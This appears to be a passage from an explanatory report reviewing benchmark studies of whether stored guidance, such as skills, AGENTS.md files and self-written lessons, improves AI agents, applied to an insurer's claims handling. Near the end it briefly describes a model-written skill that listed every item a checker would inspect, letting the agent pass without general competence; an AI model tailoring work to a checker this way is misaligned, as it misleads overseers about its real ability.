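AWS recommends automatic tests followed by approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner, for changes that give an agent more autonomy, new categories of tool, changes to guardrails and changes of model. For a new tool integration, it recommends automatic tests and a colleague's review. Since a change of model falls into the strictest group, an insurer that adopts a new model should also recheck the permissions it granted based on the old model's performance. The insurer could keep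 reviewing a random share of the permitted payments, as pathology laboratories do with their reports, and withdraw the permission if handlers start to find errors.

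## Controlled tests of whether stored corrections help later runs

An insurer might add a line about the date of loss to its procedures so that its agent handles later claims correctly. Company reports can't show whether such additions work, because they mostly compare an agent before and after several changes at once. A controlled test runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the stored guidance. In these tests, procedures from people helped a good deal with specialised tasks, while instruction files for software projects raised costs and had little effect on success. Guidance that models wrote for themselves helped in some tests and did harm in others, and it did better when the model could learn from earlier attempts.

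Few of these tests start from a reviewer's correction. They mostly show what an agent does with a lesson once somebody has written it down.

### Guidance from people

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with "skills", folders containing a written procedure and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. Contributors wrote the skills or took them from public collections. The 87 tasks cover fields such as finance, office work, natural science and software, and a program checks each result against fixed tests. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, running each task three times with the skills and three times without.

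On average, the agents completed 33.9% of tasks without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, with no material increase in running time. On the 14 office tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 53.0%.

One task asks the agent to find flood-prone river stations in American streamflow data. Without a skill, agents improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's method and gave the exact function calls, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The lesson about the date of loss similarly tells the agent about a professional convention that it might not apply unprompted.

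An agent that already completes half the tasks has less room to improve, so the study also reports the share of failures that the skills removed:

g = (success rate with skills − success rate without) / (100% − success rate without)

GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program gained 19.7 percentage points from a starting rate of 46.8%, so g, the gain as a share of the largest gain possible, was 37.0%. GLM 5.1 in the OpenHands program gained 25.7 points from 32.7%, for a g of 38.1%. By this measure, the stronger model benefited almost as much as the weaker one.

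An insurer's own procedures will probably help less than the skills in SkillsBench did. SkillsBench excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and its skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on its quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks under harder conditions. Success fell substantially when agents had to decide whether to load the skills, and when the useful skills were mixed with irrelevant ones.

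Instruction files for coding agents have a weaker record. Many software projects have a file, often called AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of every task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had provided such a file, and on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had none. It compared runs without a file, runs with a model-written file and, for the 138 tasks, runs with the developers' file.

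| Author of the file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 300 from well-known projects | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Model | 138 from lesser-known projects | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Developers | The same 138 | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | about +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, judging by the p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but one such result among four comparisons is fairly weak evidence.

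The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Cost may depend on how the agent receives the file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which such files made Codex agents more efficient, though that study did not control for this.

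The tests measured whether the code worked, so a file that made the agent follow a project's conventions would not score higher for doing so. An insurer that measures only the share of correct dates could have the same problem. A procedure that makes the agent cite a page for every date might not change that share, even though it could let handlers check claims faster.

### Guidance that models wrote for themselves

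SkillsBench also tested skills that three agents wrote themselves. In the first session, each agent read the task and wrote a skill without solving it. In the second, the agent attempted the task with only that skill to help.

| Agent program and model | No skills | Model's own skills | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
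| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, but bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the team examined, the agent never opened the skill it had written. In one task with Claude Code, the agent produced a correct result while preparing the skill, then spent the rest of the run writing the skill and never submitted the result.

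On an earlier version of the benchmark, the average effect of self-written skills was −1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills. Neither version shows a benefit, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmark's tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of the current 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86.

In SkillsBench, the models wrote their skills before they had attempted the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, had a model learn from its attempts instead. Their method, ACE, works in four steps:

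1. The agent attempts a task and marks which stored entries helped or misled it.
2. The same model, in a second role, studies the attempt and extracts a lesson.
3. In a third role, it turns the lesson into a short entry with its own identifier.
4. Ordinary software adds the entry to the list without rewriting the others.

A further step removes redundant entries. Each entry also has counters for how often it helped and how often it did harm.

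Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on financial analysis and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other apps. ACE beat other ways of adapting an agent by an average of 8.6% on the financial tasks and 10.6% on the app tasks. In one version of the test, the model learned from training tasks and was then tested on different ones, so its gains did not come from repeating known answers. ACE also took 86.9% less time to adapt than comparable methods.

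Small edits are useful because a model can lose information when it rewrites all its guidance at once. In one example using a different method, the agent's accuracy was 66.7% with 18,282 tokens of accumulated guidance. At the next update, the model condensed the guidance to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no stored guidance. This is only one example, but the insurer can easily avoid the risk by keeping each lesson as a separate entry, so that changing the line about water damage can't delete the line about liability policies.

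Later users of ACE have had trouble with how long its list of lessons grows. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) used MiniMax M2.1 to extract the lessons and write the entries. Accuracy on a financial task was lower than with DeepSeek-V3.1, and the run ended early because the list became too long for the model to read. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the public version of ACE adds entries without effective pruning, so the researchers capped the list at 100 entries. The method therefore seems to depend on which model writes the lessons and on whether poor ones are removed.

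### A loop without a human reviewer

*PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model, rather than a person, supervises a worker agent during the run. The worker, which uses the same model, can ask the supervisor questions, and the supervisor can redirect it, stop it, or save lessons for later runs. Because no person reviews the work, the results show what automatic supervision can do but provide little evidence about human correction.

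On 89 command-line tasks, PILOT succeeded 71.6% of the time, averaged over two models, compared with 66.3% for Pi, the single-agent program it extends. In one run, the worker had spent over twenty minutes adjusting a program for a programming game, but the program kept tying with test opponents the worker had made up. The supervisor told the worker to start from a published program and play the real opponents, and the worker then met every target.

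With the model GLM-5.1, such rescues explain only part of PILOT's 6.2-point lead over Pi. The researchers could trace 2.3% of PILOT's successes to a correction, or about 1.7 points of its 71.9% success rate. With Kimi-K2.6, they traced 10.6% of successes to a correction, which is more than enough to account for the 4.4-point lead.

To test the saved lessons, the team repeated the 89 tasks over 20 more rounds. The best success rate so far rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6. On average, the models generated 42.9% and 47.4% less text per task, respectively.

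These gains are probably larger than an office would see. The agents repeated the same tasks, so a lesson could help without applying to anything new. A best-so-far score also can't fall, and it tends to rise through luck alone if results vary between rounds. But chance alone is unlikely to explain PILOT's whole gain, because its best score rose by 14.6 points with GLM-5.1, compared with 2.3 for Pi and 7.9 for another program, OpenCode, under the same conditions.

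PILOT also used the benchmark's own tests after each round to select which lessons to keep, and discarded those from failed runs. The insurer has no such tests and would have to rely on its handlers. In the earlier example, 65.6% of claims are right before review. If handlers caught 54% of the wrong ones, about 19% of the claims they accepted would still be wrong, and the system would save lessons from those too.

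### Human direction during and after a run

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these studies to a controlled test of human correction. In the study, an agent built tests for other AI research agents over ten iterations. Other agents attempted the tests after each iteration, and model judges checked whether the tests were valid. The tests were meant to be valid but hard, so lower scores are better.

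In one project, the tests involved patching code with faults that quietly worsen a model's training. The agent worked without human help for five iterations and seemed to stall. The researchers then split the run in two. One branch continued without help, while in the other a person told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade patches by how the repaired code behaved.

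| Model attempting the tests | Score without human guidance | Score with human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron, which played no part in building the tests | 83.8 | 48.8 |

The instructions are the most likely cause of the difference, since both branches had the same agent, subject, sources and history. But each branch was run only once, and the three scores come from the same ten tasks, so they are not independent evidence.

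A second project, about authors' replies to peer reviewers, compared more and less detailed direction, with lower scores being better. Muse Spark scored 90 with no human direction, 84.4 when a person stated the aim in one sentence, and 43.5 with a detailed specification and a selected set of sources. The run without direction also chose its own subject, so its score is less directly comparable with the other two. Still, the pattern fits the earlier evidence that instructions help more when they supply new information.

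Neither project tested whether keeping the instructions would help the agent on its next assignment. Researchers would have to save a reviewer's corrections, let the agent draft guidance from them, have a person edit the draft, and run new cases with and without the edited guidance. None of the benchmarks here does this. Lovable's practice of randomly withholding reviewed entries comes closest. Some of the developers' AGENTS.md files may also have started as model drafts that people edited, but Gloaguen and colleagues don't separate those from the rest.

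### How stored lessons go wrong

Good advice can be wrong for a particular case. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with skills than without, by up to 7.4 points. In a task about scheduling exams, agents followed a general recipe instead of a better method they would have used unprompted. In some engineering tasks, the skill prescribed a heavy calculation where a simple one would have worked. Li, Liu and colleagues recommend that a skill state where it applies and offer a simpler fallback. The insurer's lesson should say that it applies to household water damage, so that the agent doesn't use it for claims-made liability policies.

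Another way to limit the damage is to use a lesson only on the kind of task it came from until tests show that it works on others. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a system with separate lists of lessons for narrow groups of tasks, broader families and all tasks, in which a lesson needs evidence from several groups before it moves to a broader list. An insurer could start by using the burst pipe lesson in water damage claims and extend it to fire and theft claims only after testing it there.

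An agent may also repeat the author's mistake without questioning it. One SkillsBench task asks for the mass of a scanned object. A model-written skill stated that the scan's measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs the team examined, the agent ran the script and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000, although it did everything else correctly. The human-written skill warned against this assumption. Ten days later, the team changed the checker to also accept the millimetre reading, so it is debatable whether the agent's answer was wrong. A handler's mistaken reason could spread in the same way, and colleagues might take time to agree that it was wrong.

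Problems can also come from the amount of guidance. Tasks with one skill improved by 18.0 points and those with two or three by 19.0, but tasks with four or more improved by only 10.1. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect conflicting advice or extra work for the agent. Length shows a similar pattern:

| Length of the skills' instructions | Tasks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 points |
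| Standard | 22 | 21.5 points |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 points |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 points |

The researchers did not test short and long instructions on the same task, so differences between tasks may explain part of the difference in results. The last row covers only five tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the length of AGENTS.md files had no significant effect; the developers' versions averaged 641 words. Zhang and colleagues argue that models work better with long, detailed guidance because they can pick out what matters.

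These positions conflict less than they seem to. ACE's list is long, but each entry is a short, specific lesson, whereas a comprehensive skill may include pages of background the agent already knows. The insurer could keep many lessons and load only those that apply to the current claim, as Meta's routing indexes do.

Even a reliable agent will miss some instructions if enough of them apply at once. If it follows each instruction 99% of the time and lapses are independent, it would follow all 10 of 10 instructions in 90% of runs, all 50 of 50 in 61%, and all 100 of 100 in 37%. At 99.9% per instruction, it would follow all 100 in 90% of runs. Real lapses are unlikely to be independent, and many would do no harm, but the arithmetic is another reason to use software to enforce any condition that must always hold.

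### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what the models already know. In SkillsBench, skills raised success by 28.8 points in natural science but by 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models have probably seen more relevant material in training. AGENTS.md files are used in software engineering, and they often contain a project overview that the agent can work out by itself. Agents with such a file were no quicker to reach the files they needed to change. Similarly, a claims agent would not need an explanation of what insurance is, but the company's own rule for assigning a date to a slow leak could help it a good deal.

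The benefit can also shrink when the model changes. In OpenHands, skills added 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but 8.4 for the newer Opus 4.8. The drop is small and may be due to other differences between the models, but an insurer can't assume that a lesson will stay as useful after an upgrade.

How closely the test tasks resemble the ones that produced the lesson matters at least as much. PILOT's agents repeated the tasks they had learned from, while ACE's faced new tasks in familiar apps. SkillsBench rejected skills that contained answers to specific tasks, and its experiment with self-written skills shows why. In a rare case where a model's skill beat the human-written one, the skill listed the exact parts of a web page to repair and every item the checker would inspect. The agent passed, but the skill would have been of little use on another page.

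A replay test has the same weakness. If the agent handles the burst pipe claim correctly after reading a lesson drawn from that claim, the insurer learns only that the agent can apply the lesson where it obviously fits. To learn more, the insurer needs to test claims that weren't used to write the lesson. Some should contain the same confusion between dates, and others should only look similar, such as a claim where the owner phoned on the day of the damage. The insurer should run each claim several times with the lesson and several times without it.

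### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark tasks have to stay fixed while researchers compare agents, so lessons don't go out of date during the test. In an office, a lesson that was right when a handler wrote it can be wrong six months later because the insurer has changed its policy wording, much as Lovable's stored solutions became outdated. A benchmark could test for this by changing a policy halfway through and measuring how long the agent keeps applying the old one.

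Benchmarks also need answers that a program can check, which excludes most cases where experts disagree, for example about whether a leak was sudden or gradual. One handler's correction is least safe to reuse in those cases. Researchers could give the same files to several handlers and measure how often the agent's answer falls within the range they accept, but this would take far more of the handlers' time than an automatic check.

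The published figures cover computing costs and running time but not the labour of finding, writing and approving the guidance. The SkillsBench team put every task that passed its automatic checks through at least one 30-minute review, and kept 87 of 400 submissions. For a company, whether such careful review is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the lesson applies. Suppose a procedure takes ten hours to write, test and approve, and prevents one error in every 100 claims of a certain type, each of which would take an hour to repair. The company recovers those ten hours after 1,000 such claims. An insurer that handles 1,000 a day would reach that point within a day, but one that handles five a week would need nearly four years, and its policy may have changed by then.
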